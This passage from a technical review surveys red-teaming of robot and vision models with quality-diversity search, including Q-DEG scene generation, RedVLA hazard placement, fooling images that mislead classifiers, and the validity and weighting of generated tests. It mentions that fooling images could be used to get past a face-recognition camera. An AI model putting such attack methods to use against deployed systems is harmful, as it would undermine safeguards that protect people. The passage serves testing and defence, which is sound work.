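and Q-DEG discards the scene about 66% of the time. The next table gives the same calculation for other success rates, along with the average score that each scene would get over many evaluations.

| True success rate | Chance that all four attempts fail | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 25% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.03 |

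The average score peaks at a success rate of about 37%. A scene where the policy succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.20, nearly as much as one where it succeeds 10% of the time. Q-DEG therefore mostly searches for scenes of medium difficulty, even though its objective is a failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues say they need the gate because the policy learns from its own successful attempts, and a scene where it never succeeds provides nothing to imitate. Q-DIG could reuse human demonstrations because the movements stayed the same, but nobody had demonstrated the tasks in Q-DEG's altered scenes.

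The gate is sensible for that purpose, but in a safety audit it removes some of the most important results. A scene in which the robot always fails could be impossible, for example because the camera can't see the bowl, or it could be an ordinary scene in which a serious fault causes the failures. The gate scores both as zero. Regret, the objective in the football study, avoids this problem when another agent can do better from the same position, but here a task counts as possible only if the policy itself sometimes succeeds.

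Another experiment suggests that the gate can exclude most scenes. Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range of each number instead of staying near the defaults. Of the 800 scenes the budget allows, an average of 179 gave a mix of successes and failures for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT, and none for π0-FAST, a model related to π0.5. According to Zhao and colleagues, the policies failed consistently in the excluded scenes, which were far from anything in their training. They treated this as a weakness of even sampling, because it yielded little to train on. An auditor would want to know how many of those scenes a person could have completed by steering the same arm.

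Adapting Q-DEG for an audit would not be hard. The program could keep a separate list of scenes with four failures and run them again. In 30 attempts, a policy with a 10% success rate on a scene would have only a 4% chance of failing every time. Scenes that still had no successes would need a different check, such as having a person or another control program attempt the task.

### Learning from occasional successes

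For each scene with both successes and failures, Q-DEG keeps the shortest successful attempt. Zhao and colleagues set aside 20% of these scenes for testing and trained each policy to imitate its own successes in the rest. They added 10% of the original training data to reduce forgetting. The table shows success rates before and after this training.

| Model | Default tasks | Held-out Q-DEG scenes | Held-out random scenes | Held-out CMA-ES scenes |
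|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.80%, 89.60% | 54.83%, 56.13% | 29.15%, 48.73% | 27.90%, 29.82% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.20%, 93.80% | 47.19%, 69.13% | 56.25%, 78.13% | 45.75%, 75.79% |
| π0.5 | 98.40%, 95.60% | 38.03%, 81.81% | 77.38%, 88.09% | 54.98%, 58.00% |

The best result is for π0.5, whose success rate in held-out Q-DEG scenes rose from 38.03% to 81.81%. Its success rate on the default tasks fell from 98.40% to 95.60%, which is an increase from 8 to 22 failures in 500 attempts.

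Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the robot meets unusual scenes. If x is the share of scenes that resemble the held-out Q-DEG scenes and the rest resemble the default tasks, π0.5 breaks even when

43.78 · x = 2.80 · (1 − x),

which gives x = 6%. For OpenVLA-OFT the figure is about 10%, and for π0-FAST about 85%.

On this comparison, retraining hurt π0-FAST more than it helped, since the policy gained 1.30 points on the held-out Q-DEG scenes and lost 7.20 on the default tasks. The search was supposed to find difficult scenes, but even before retraining, π0-FAST did better on the Q-DEG scenes (54.83%) than on the random ones (29.15%). The gate may partly explain this, because a weak policy fails all four attempts in many hard scenes. However, π0-FAST improved much more on the random scenes, and its average over all four test sets rose from 52.17% to 56.07%. Training it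 on successes from the random or CMA-ES scenes instead lowered that average.

Q-DEG also had the best average for the other two models, but for π0.5 its lead over CMA-ES was small (80.88% compared with 79.14%). Training with CMA-ES did considerably better than Q-DEG on the held-out CMA-ES scenes, reaching 69.17%. Sampling scenes evenly also did better than Q-DEG there, at 60.19%, and averaged 75.7% over the four test sets, compared with 68.70% for random changes near the defaults. Evenly sampled scenes were therefore useful for training the strongest model, because it succeeded in enough of them.

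The gate applies to the test scenes as well as the training scenes, so every held-out scene had at least one success in its first four attempts. The rise to 81.81% therefore does not show whether π0.5 improved in scenes where it had failed all four attempts.

Zhao and colleagues then tested π0.5 on a real arm with two tasks: taking a bowl from the centre of the table and taking the bowl next to a plate. They first trained it on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task, then ran each search for 832 attempts in a simulated copy of the setup. They gave the original policy the same amount of extra training on its old demonstrations, so that Q-DEG would not benefit just from longer training. They tested each policy on the real arm 20 times per task.

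The original policy and those trained with the other methods often moved the gripper to the same wrong place, such as an empty part of the table. The policy trained with Q-DEG went to the right bowl more consistently, which fits the idea that varied scenes make a policy less likely to memorise positions. But the policy had three minutes for each attempt, which counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the right bowl, even if the robot never lifted it. With only 20 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so there were too few trials for precise comparisons.

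Retraining can create new faults that the original search would not find. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports that a spotlight reduced the success rates of VLAs to zero, and that making the models robust to lighting can leave them blind to colour. Q-DEG also varies lighting and colours, but its test tasks identify the bowl by its position, so they might not reveal such a fault. Neither Q-DIG nor Q-DEG includes a second search against the retrained policy. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, a second search found many new failures after the old ones had nearly disappeared.

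### Robots that finish the task and do damage

Q-DIG and Q-DEG check whether the robot completes its task, but a robot can complete its task and still do harm, for example by knocking over a glass while moving a bowl to the right place. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts unsafe actions separately from task failures. Its method, which does not use QD search, first records where the gripper travels and grasps in an ordinary scene. It places a hazardous or fragile object there, then moves the object closer to the gripper's path each round until the robot does something unsafe or ten rounds have passed.

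Averaged over hazard types, the share of attempts in which the robot took the unsafe action ranged from 64.9% with OpenVLA to 95.5% with π0.5 across six models. In most of the unsafe attempts, the robot either completed its task or was working on the right objects. Q-DEG's objective would count a completed task as a success whatever else the robot did, and Q-DEG might add that attempt to the training data.

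RedVLA also requires the task to remain possible, but it does not use the policy's success as proof. It checks the first placement, then moves only the added object, which Zhang and colleagues argue leaves a safe way to do the task. This argument is weaker evidence than an actual success, since the added object could block the gripper's path. In some of their scenes, all six models went for the hazardous object instead of the one in the instruction, and task success fell almost to zero. A gate like Q-DEG's would have given nearly all of those scenes a score of zero.

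## What became of playability

One successful run by an agent proves that a Mario level can be finished, but a failed run doesn't prove that the level is impossible. If the agent dies at a gap 40% of the way through, the gap may be too wide for any jump, or the agent may have jumped too early, and its progress is 40% in both cases.

A level designer can usually ignore the difference. The level scores 40 either way when the objective is progress, and the designer picks another level that the agent finished. At worst, the designer loses a good level. A tester who reverses the objective gives the same level a score of 60 and has to know why the player died. If the agent jumped too early, it has a fault that someone can correct, but if the gap is too wide, the tester learns nothing about the agent.

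The problem grows as agents improve, because impossible levels make up a larger share of their failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated levels are impossible. An agent that fails 20% of the other 950 has 190 avoidable failures, so impossible levels make up 50 of its 240 failures, or 21%. A better agent that fails 2% of them has 19 avoidable failures, and impossible levels make up 72% of its failures. Riccio and Tonella saw a similar pattern in their 2020 work on DeepJanus.

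### Four requirements instead of one

A game designer can check several things at once by having an agent play a level, but for a robot test, it helps to check them separately.

- A test is well formed if it has all the parts it needs, such as a pot in a kitchen.
- It is physically possible if it could exist outside the simulator, so two bottles can't occupy the same space.
- It is solvable if some agent could succeed in it.
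- It is likely to occur if robots will meet something like it in use.

The first two requirements make up validity. A kitchen with its only pot on a shelf four metres up is valid, but no ordinary robot arm could cook in it. The last requirement hardly matters in games, because the designer decides which levels players see.

Researchers often treat these requirements together. In his example of the arm and the cooking pot, Nikolaidis wants the pot within the robot's reach, with no decorative object on top of it or under it. The first rule is about solvability, while the second mostly reflects what people do in real kitchens.

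| Case | Well formed | Physically possible | Solvable | Likely to occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario scenes | Generator trained on human-made levels | Rules of the game | Agent's progress as the objective | Not needed |
| Random worlds for a mobile robot | Rules of the generator | Robots start on open ground | A* finds a route | No check |
| Evolved roads | No road may cross itself | Limit on sharp turns, in the competition | Lane without gaps | No check |
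| Kitchens for two cooks | Repair | Repair | Repair, plus a reference robot in the failure search | Generator trained on kitchens from the game |
| Joystick-controlled arm | Parameter limits | Parameter limits, plus some trials on a real arm | Researchers reran two failures with a changed program | Limits on how far the operator strays |
| Packages on a shared table | Repair | Repair | Repair keeps packages within reach | Limits on the simulated person's speed and rationality |
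| Football positions | Parameter limits | Parameter limits | Reference agents | No check |
| Reworded instructions | Language model sees the scene | Scene stays the same | Occasional success of the policy | People ranked how human the wording sounded |
| Altered table scenes | Parameter limits and repair | Parameter limits and repair | Occasional success of the policy | No check |

The last column is the weakest. Some of these studies exclude behaviour that seems unrealistic, but none estimates how often a scenario would occur.

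### Failures that each check misses

A search with parameter limits cannot find failures outside those limits. In the joystick study, the operator's path could stray by at most 5 centimetres at each waypoint. A person with a severe tremor might stray further, but the archive contains no scenarios with larger deviations. Limits on individual parameters can also allow impossible combinations, since two objects may each be in a permitted place and still overlap.

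Repair changes awkward scenarios before the robot is tested in them. In the accident that Nikolaidis describes, the arm drops a pot of boiling water because the stove is too far away for it to carry a full pot there. Suppose a repair program has a rule that the stove must be within reach. If the rule uses the arm's reach with an empty pot, the search can still find the accident. If it uses the reach with a full pot, the program moves the stove closer and the test misses an accident that could still happen in people's homes.

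Comparison with reference agents can't reveal a failure they all share, which is why Samvelyan and colleagues call their measured regret a lower bound. They also point out that different reference agents may do well in different situations. Luck aside, adding an agent to the pool can reveal more failures but can't hide any, so even a weak agent may be worth including if it plays differently from the others.

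Requiring the agent under test to succeed occasionally excludes its most consistent failures and makes the test depend on its skill. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, many of the scenes drawn evenly from the permitted ranges gave mixed results for π0.5, but none did for π0-FAST. π0.5's occasional successes show that those scenes were solvable, but a tester with only π0-FAST would have no such proof for any of the difficult scenes. Running π0.5 in the scenes where π0-FAST always fails would be a simple way to recover some of the excluded failures.

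Reworded instructions are easier to check. If the robot can do the task when given the original instruction, the task is possible, and a person only has to read the new instruction to see whether it means the same thing. An accurate rewording could then stay in the archive even if the robot fails every time it is used.

An instruction can be worded accurately even if hardly anyone would say it, and a tester could reasonably give a low priority to a failure found with such an instruction. But deleting every unlikely scenario would be a mistake, because a rare accident with boiling water may matter more than a common delay.

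An agent completing a level is stronger evidence that the level is solvable than limits or repair, which depend on somebody having written the right rules. But a level may still be solvable when an agent fails to complete it, as with the player who died at the gap.

### Pictures that only a network recognised

An early experiment shows what a search can produce when it checks none of this. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures for neural networks that recognise images. Each label a network could give, such as "starfish" or "baseball", had its own cell, and the objective was the network's confidence in that label. Unlike in ordinary MAP-Elites, each new picture competed for every cell and replaced the elite wherever it scored higher.

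They made pictures in two ways. One altered each pixel separately, starting from random noise. The other evolved small networks that calculate a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns.

The first target was a network that classified handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. In fewer than 50 generations, every run of the pixel method produced pictures that the network labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though people saw only noise in them. The patterned pictures had more strokes but were no more recognisable as digits.

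The second target was a version of AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The pixel method worked less well on it, reaching a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. With patterned pictures, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

Many of the patterned pictures contained some feature of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Those features were enough to distinguish each class from the other 999, and the objective did not reward anything more.

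Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, and their method could make them. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose which pictures will have offspring, the same kind of small network had produced pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise. The visitors' choices provided a check on recognisability that the confidence score did not.

These pictures reveal a fault in AlexNet, which could have given every label a low confidence but didn't. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that someone could exploit this fault to get past a face-recognition security camera. The pictures can't show how well AlexNet identifies starfish, because they contain no starfish.

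Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling pictures and retrained the networks, with mixed results. For digits, a new search after each of 15 rounds still found fooling pictures that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For photographs, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the new class. They count these as correct answers because the same kind of small network made the pictures. For testers, this result suggests that a system trained on invalid tests may learn to recognise the test generator.

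Game researchers had less reason to worry about validity. Gravina and colleagues list pictures made by this method as an example of generated content, with the network's confidence as the measure of quality and with no constraints. A university art museum accepted some of the fooling pictures in a selective competition. An artist can use a picture that a network mislabels as a starfish without deciding what the correct label is, but a tester has to decide that first.

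### How often generated tests are invalid

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how common such problems are. They define an image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. The image doesn't have to look realistic, because a digitally altered dog may look very strange and still be recognisable as an animal.

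Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, and four of the five on ordinary photographs. None uses MAP-Elites, but two, DLFuzz and DeepJanus, are the tools that Zohdinasab and colleagues compared with DeepHyperion. For each of the two digit tasks, each generator made 100 images meant to show a five. For the ordinary photographs, each of the four made 20 images meant to show a pizza. The classifier had labeled every image as something else, so each counted as a failure. Two people then judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella left out those on which the two disagreed.

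A valid image can still be a bad test. If a generator turns a five into a six and the classifier outputs "six", the generator records a failure even though the output is correct. Riccio and Tonella therefore also counted how many of the valid images still showed the original digit.

| Generator | Handwritten digits: valid | Valid digits that were still a five | House numbers: valid | Valid house numbers that were still a five | House numbers: real mistakes by the classifier |
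|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | 5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so it is approximate. On average, about a third of the apparent failures on house numbers were real mistakes by the classifier.

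Like the Mario search, Sinvad alters points in the latent space of a generative network. The resulting house numbers looked convincing to people, but nearly all of them showed a different digit from the original. Turning one good level into a different good level is a success for a level generator, but in a test the same kind of change makes the expected answer wrong.

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. DLFuzz made only slight changes and kept its images readable, while DeepXplore sometimes made them almost completely white or black. Small changes are more likely to keep images readable, but they also keep the search close to the original images, so it may never find failures that occur only on less familiar ones.

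Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators, programs that reject an image if it differs too much from the classifier's training images. The validators accepted 84% of the images, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. But they rejected all 46 house numbers from DeepJanus that people had agreed were readable, because these were in black and white. For ordinary photographs, they accepted everything, including four Sinvad images that people had agreed were meaningless.

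The validators check whether an image resembles the training data, which is closer to a test of whether it is likely to occur than of whether it is valid. A tester who relies on them will discard unfamiliar but readable images, on which the classifier may be particularly likely to fail.

More recent work combines automated checks with human judgement. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) use several measures to compare images and have people label only some of them. This raised average accuracy in telling valid images from invalid ones by at least 12.9% over the baselines. In *XMutant* (2025), people judge whether generated inputs are valid and whether they keep their original label. For altered film reviews, the validity check instead has ChatGPT classify each review five times, as positive, negative or invalid.

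These checks are useful, but they don't necessarily affect how researchers compare generators. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the most common measure is the number of failure-causing inputs a generator finds with given testing resources. A generator that turns fives into sixes will score very well on this measure unless someone removes the bad tests first.

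*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), on generated scenes for industrial robots, warns that repeatedly revising scenes to pass checks may favour those that are easier to verify, though it does not measure this effect. It also notes that researchers have not exhaustively tested whether performance across generated scenes predicts performance in the real world, so even a scene that passes every check may predict it poorly.

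### Should a safety test include impossible tasks?

Most of the checks above treat an impossible task as a bad test. That makes sense for measuring skill, but robots in homes will sometimes get tasks they can't do, and they should then stop safely. In the boiling-water accident, a more cautious robot would have left the pot where it was and also failed the task, but without scalding anyone. If testers remove every impossible task, they can't tell these two robots apart.

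Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, accept part of this argument. They call a failure spurious if the test breaks the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. In one of their examples, an autopilot must bring an aircraft to a given altitude within 500 seconds. It fails if the pilot keeps the nose down and the throttle nearly closed for the first 300 seconds, but that is not a fault in the autopilot. Jodat and colleagues still want systems to have safeguards against such inputs, because pilots can make mistakes and sensors can malfunction.

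They object that these failures reveal little about how well the system does its main job. In their other example, a program divides internet traffic into classes of different priority. Tests that use three of the classes at more than 75% of their combined maximum always fail, however well the program is designed. A tester could collect thousands of these failures and become confident in a method that has found no design fault.

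Impossible tests can hide real faults in a quality-diversity archive. If a real fault makes the robot fail in 70% of attempts and an impossible scenario in the same cell makes it fail in 100%, the archive keeps only the impossible scenario. One such scenario in each cell is enough to hide every avoidable failure. The impossible scenarios also become parents, and many of their offspring will probably be impossible too.

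This is a strong reason not to mix the two kinds of test, but it doesn't justify deleting the impossible ones, which need a different definition of success.

| What the robot does | If the task is possible | If the task is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Completes it safely | Pass | Cannot happen |
| Stops safely without completing it | Failure of skill | Pass |
| Causes avoidable harm | Failure of safety | Failure of safety |

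If stopping safely counts as a pass, an agent can pass a test even when the task is impossible. Some harm will still be unavoidable, for example when a pedestrian steps out a metre in front of a fast car, and testers would need a reference agent or other evidence to recognise those cases. They also need to check results on both possible and impossible tasks, because a robot that never moves would pass nearly all the impossible ones.

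Game researchers had already developed Constrained MAP-Elites, which stores playable and broken levels in separate populations within each cell. A safety search could use one population for possible tasks, ranked by how often the robot fails, and the other for impossible tasks, ranked by how much harm the robot causes, so that neither kind would replace the other in the archive. None of the robot searches described here does this.

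Someone would still have to sort the scenarios. Jodat and colleagues have a program learn rules that predict which tests will fail, and experts then decide whether the failures are spurious. For the autopilot, the researchers checked a rule against the aircraft's handbook. The rules averaged 83% accuracy and 72% precision, so about 28% of the tests they predicted would fail actually passed. Deleting every test that matches a rule would therefore remove some useful ones, while moving those tests to a separate population would keep them available. Once an expert has confirmed a rule, engineers can also use it as a safeguard, for example to warn a pilot who is about to make the climb impossible.

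## What became of diversity

Safety researchers took the archive from level design, along with three conventions: people choose the measures, every cell counts equally, and each cell keeps one elite. These conventions do little harm in level design, but they can mislead testers who use an archive to judge which faults a robot has and how serious they are.

### Who chooses the measures

A hand-picked measure shows how failures depend on a factor an engineer already suspected. In their study of the joystick-controlled arm, Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured noise and distance. They note that whether the bottles were in line also mattered, but they did not measure it. They generally advise starting with a few measures and adding new ones based on the failures found.

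Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a sensible measure of how rationally the operator steered, but its scale was wrong. The measure has no natural upper limit and the archive needed one, so they capped it at 1,000. Many elites piled up at the cap, where the archive did not separate good operators from nearly perfect ones.

Learned measures can detect differences that nobody thought to specify. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* introduced Q-DEG, which sorts scenes by the activity inside the robot's own neural network. If bottles in a line produced different activity from bottles side by side, the two arrangements could land in different cells. But a network that is insensitive to alignment might respond to both in the same way, and that insensitivity could be the fault the tester is looking for. A distance in centimetres avoids this problem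 because it doesn't depend on the robot's network.

A learned measure also has to give similar values each time the same policy runs, or the policy will move between cells in the archive. *AutoQD* (2025), which learns measures of how a policy behaves, tested this on up to 100 policies from each of several archives. Its measures varied little between runs, so a few runs were enough to assign a policy to a cell. But an engineer still has to work out what the measures mean.

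Measures can also come from a written specification. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) tested a customer-service agent built on a language model. A generator extracted 30 requirements from an airline's policy document and wrote three test conversations for each: an ordinary one, an unusual one, and one with a difficult but well-meaning customer. Yadav then introduced seven defects into the agent, one at a time, to see whether the tests would reveal them.

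One defect made the agent always transfer customers to a human. In a separate set of hand-written airline tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%. Only 9 of the 90 generated conversations were about transfers, and for a second agent, in retail, the generator had extracted no requirement about them. The overall pass rate for the airline fell by 14 percentage points, but the grid had no column for transfers that would have pointed to the cause. Yadav proposes measures based on what the agent does, such as which tools it uses and whether it transfers the customer, but has not tested them.

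| Source of the measure | Example | What it makes visible | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's choice | Distance between bottles | The effect of a suspected cause | Causes nobody suspected |
| The policy's network | Q-DEG's two dimensions | Scenes to which the policy responds differently | Differences the policy ignores |
| Written specification | An airline's cancellation rule | Rules that have no tests | Behaviour that no rule mentions |
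| Record of behaviour | Transfers to a human | Changes in what the agent does | Different causes of the same behaviour |

### When every cell counts equally

Suppose testers compare two systems on an archive of 100 cells. For simplicity, assume each system fails every task in its bad cells and passes all others.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with failures | 40 | 2 |
| Share of expected use in those cells | 0.1% | 5% |
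| QD-score, with failure rate as the objective | 40 | 2 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 tasks | 10 | 500 |

The archive makes A look twenty times worse, but B would fail fifty times as often in use. If wᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the average failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_M p_M.

The QD-score leaves out the weights. It also uses the worst scenario found in each cell instead of the average one, so adding weights to a finished archive would not produce a risk estimate. For example, suppose a cell accounts for 10% of use and its elite always fails, but scenarios in the cell fail 1% of the time on average. The cell adds 0.1 percentage points to the real failure rate, but a calculation based on its elite would add 10.

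One good reply to this criticism is that expected use is often unknown, especially for a robot that nobody has bought yet, and may change as people learn what the robot can do. Another is that archives are meant to find failures, not to estimate risk. If a search divided 10,000 simulations according to expected use, only about 10 would fall in A's bad cells, so at least 30 of the 40 would get none. Despite failing less often in expected use, A would also be the more dangerous system if each of its failures did over fifty times as much harm as one of B's.

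Equal weights are therefore reasonable for deciding where to search but poor for judging which system is safer. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds a similar problem in the CARLA Leaderboard, which ranks self-driving programs in simulation. The ranking combines failures from non-critical, critical and abnormal tests, with no explanation of how the number of each relates to how often such cases occur on real roads.

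Testers can also use rough priorities. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) suggests, for example, trying every situation with an estimated probability of at least one in a million. *Targeting the Right Situations* (2026) proposes testing autonomous drones for mines in the most critical scenarios first. This requires only ranking the risks, though a wrong ranking would delay the tests that matter most.

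Equal weighting can also hide a complete breakdown. In another of Yadav's experiments, the agent lost the tool it needed to cancel reservations. This affected 12 of the 90 generated conversations, 8 of which the agent had previously passed. Failing all 8 would lower the overall pass rate by 8.9 percentage points (8/90). Yadav had decided beforehand to count only drops of more than 10 points, so this defect alone could not have triggered an alarm.

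The agent did fail all 8. In the hand-written set, it failed all three affected tasks that it had passed before, yet its total rose from 25 to 27 passes out of 50 because its results on other tasks happened to improve. On the 12 affected conversations alone, the drop was 67 points. These figures come from a small pilot in which each test ran once and one language model acted as agent, customer and judge. When Yadav repeated the affected hand-written tasks, two of the three original passes did not recur. But the limit of 8.9 points follows from simple arithmetic, and testers can calculate such limits for their own tests before anything breaks.

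### What a failure probability would require

To estimate how often a robot will fail, testers need to know how often each kind of scenario occurs in use. They then have to sample scenarios with those probabilities, or with other known probabilities and correct for the difference. MAP-Elites does neither, because it creates new scenarios from earlier ones that it kept for their results.

Testers also need enough trials. If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 0.001 and n = 3,000. So 3,000 trials without a failure would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million, with the same confidence, would take about three million trials without a failure.

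Alexander and colleagues write that testing alone cannot support a claim of fewer than one dangerous software failure per 10,000 hours. By the same calculation, even that claim would take about 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running.

Subset simulation reduces the number of trials by dividing a rare event into steps that are each more common. Suppose a robot comes within 50 centimetres of a person in one run out of ten. In a tenth of those runs it comes within 10 centimetres, and in a tenth of those it touches the person. The probability of contact is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and testers can estimate each step from far fewer runs than they would need to estimate contact directly. The estimate still depends on realistic starting probabilities and on simulated people who behave much like real ones.

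### One fault in many cells, many faults in one cell

The number of cells with failures is a poor guide to the number of faults. In the joystick study, changing one term in the arm's cost function fixed two failures at opposite ends of the archive, one with a noisy operator and the other with a nearly perfect operator.

One cell can also hide several faults. In that study, every scenario that ran out of time scored 10, so once one filled a cell, no later scenario could replace it. For example, the first scenario might have failed because the operator strayed towards the wrong bottle. If the search later put one bottle behind the other and the arm got stuck for a different reason, that scenario would also score 10, and the program would discard it.

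An engineer who then corrected the first fault and reran the elite would see the arm succeed, but the second fault would remain, with no record of it in the archive. Rerunning the whole search after each correction would help, because other failures could then fill the cell.

Keeping several solutions per cell helps too. The EGAD collection of objects for grippers kept up to four. Q-DEG can store more than one scene in a cell, but its objective counts only the highest failure rate in each cell, so the search gains little from finding a second fault behind the same kind of scene. A tester can also save every failing scenario in a separate list, which takes almost no space when a few numbers describe each one.

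An engineer can estimate how many faults the failures represent by correcting one fault and rerunning every failing scenario. If 24 of 30 now succeed, that correction was enough for those 24. The other six may share another cause or have several. This works better than grouping failures by appearance, but the engineer has to understand at least one failure well enough to correct it.

Counting failures without removing near-duplicates can make a set of tests look far more varied than it is. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 scenarios, of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those 4 with different objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

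*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for assessing tests in driving simulators, counts valid failures, distinct types of failure and duplicates separately instead of giving a single score. It also reports what share of the apparent failures is valid. A search that produced 30 valid failures and 10 caused by invalid or faulty simulations would get 75%, and the count of distinct types would show if all 30 were of one type.

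### Does covering more situations find more faults?

Alexander and colleagues developed Arnold and Alexander's idea of situation coverage, the share of possible situations that a set of tests includes. *SCALOFT* (2025) applies it to drones in mines and contrasts it with older ways of judging tests. Under those, testers might check a stated requirement, such as that the drone slows down when it detects a person, or fly the drone through a fixed series of points. To test for situation coverage, they put random obstacles in the mine and observe how the drone responds.

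Alexander and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot whose designers never thought of snow. Tests of every written requirement would miss the problem, and so would tests of every line of code, because no line deals with snow. A list of ground surfaces to cover might at least prompt somebody to add snow.

To calculate coverage, testers have to group situations and assume that the robot will either fail in the same way throughout a group or not fail in it at all. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis and argue that a coverage figure is worth little without a reason to believe the hypothesis. They also warn that a program could reach high coverage with many easy tests that each include one new element, and recommend using other criteria as well.

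Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tested whether higher coverage finds more faults. The simulated car had to reach a target on a road network without hitting parked or moving cars, leaving the road, or crossing into the other lane without good reason. The researchers wrote 20 faults into its software, such as a shorter sensor range, and chose seven for the experiment.

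They sorted maps by three distances: from the car's starting point to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. They divided each distance into six ranges, which gave 6³ = 216 cells. The program made maps at random and simulated a map only if its cell was still empty. A second program, with the same computing time, simulated every random map it made. Each simulated map ran seven times, once with each fault, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment five times.

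| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated, on average | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found across all maps | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Coverage more than doubled, but both methods found every fault. The guided method's maps revealed slightly more faults each, but it produced fewer maps. Its total was about 860 detections, compared with 980 for the random method (number of maps multiplied by faults per map). In a further set of runs, with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault (r² = 0.1681).

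The small advantage per map may have come from longer journeys rather than from variety. The guided method favoured maps with long journeys because it had to fill the cells for distant targets, and a longer journey gives the car more chances to overtake. The method's advantage was 16 percentage points for two faults that appeared only when the car overtook, and 3 to 6 points for the others.

Hawkins and Alexander had hoped for a clearer result and suspect that the faults were too easy to find. They had chosen those seven because the car already had so many unintended faults that it got into trouble in about a third of runs with no seeded fault. An accident could therefore count as a detection even if the seeded fault did not cause it. If all seven faults had been active but harmless, a typical map would still have appeared to reveal about two of them (7 × 1/3). Hawkins and Alexander expect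 coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults appear only in unusual combinations of circumstances, but this experiment could not test that.

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) accounted for accidental faults by running the same 100 situations with and without seeded faults. It counted only the additional failures as detections of the seeded faults.

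The 2019 result is a good reason to doubt that covering more cells, on its own, will reveal more faults. It is not direct evidence against MAP-Elites, because the guided program kept the first map in each cell and made the next one from scratch, without looking for worse accidents or altering maps that had caused them. The three measures were distances, chosen because they were easy to calculate. A measure such as how often the car has to overtake might have revealed more faults, but someone would first have had to suspect that overtaking mattered.

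### Archives without cells

A cell boundary can separate two nearly identical failures. If cells are 10 centimetres wide, a scenario with bottles 9.9 centimetres apart counts as different from one with bottles 10.1 centimetres apart, but scenarios with bottles 10.1 and 19.9 centimetres apart count as the same. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) replaces cells with a score that changes gradually with distance.

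They compare each solution to a lamp whose brightness is its objective value. At a point b in the space of measures, the value is the brightest light that reaches it:

v(b) = the largest of fᵢ · exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²),

where fᵢ is the objective value of solution i, dᵢ is its distance from b, and σ sets how far the light spreads. Adding up v over the whole space gives the Soft QD score. As σ approaches zero, the result becomes equivalent to an ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid.

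That total is hard to calculate, so their algorithm, SQUAD, uses an approximation. It adds up the objective values and subtracts a penalty for each pair of solutions:

Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−dᵢⱼ² / γ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two solutions and γ sets how far apart they have to be before the penalty becomes small. Two failures that each score 1 would have these totals.

| Distance between the failures | Penalty | Total |
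|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| γ/2 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| γ | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| 2γ | 0.02 | 1.98 |

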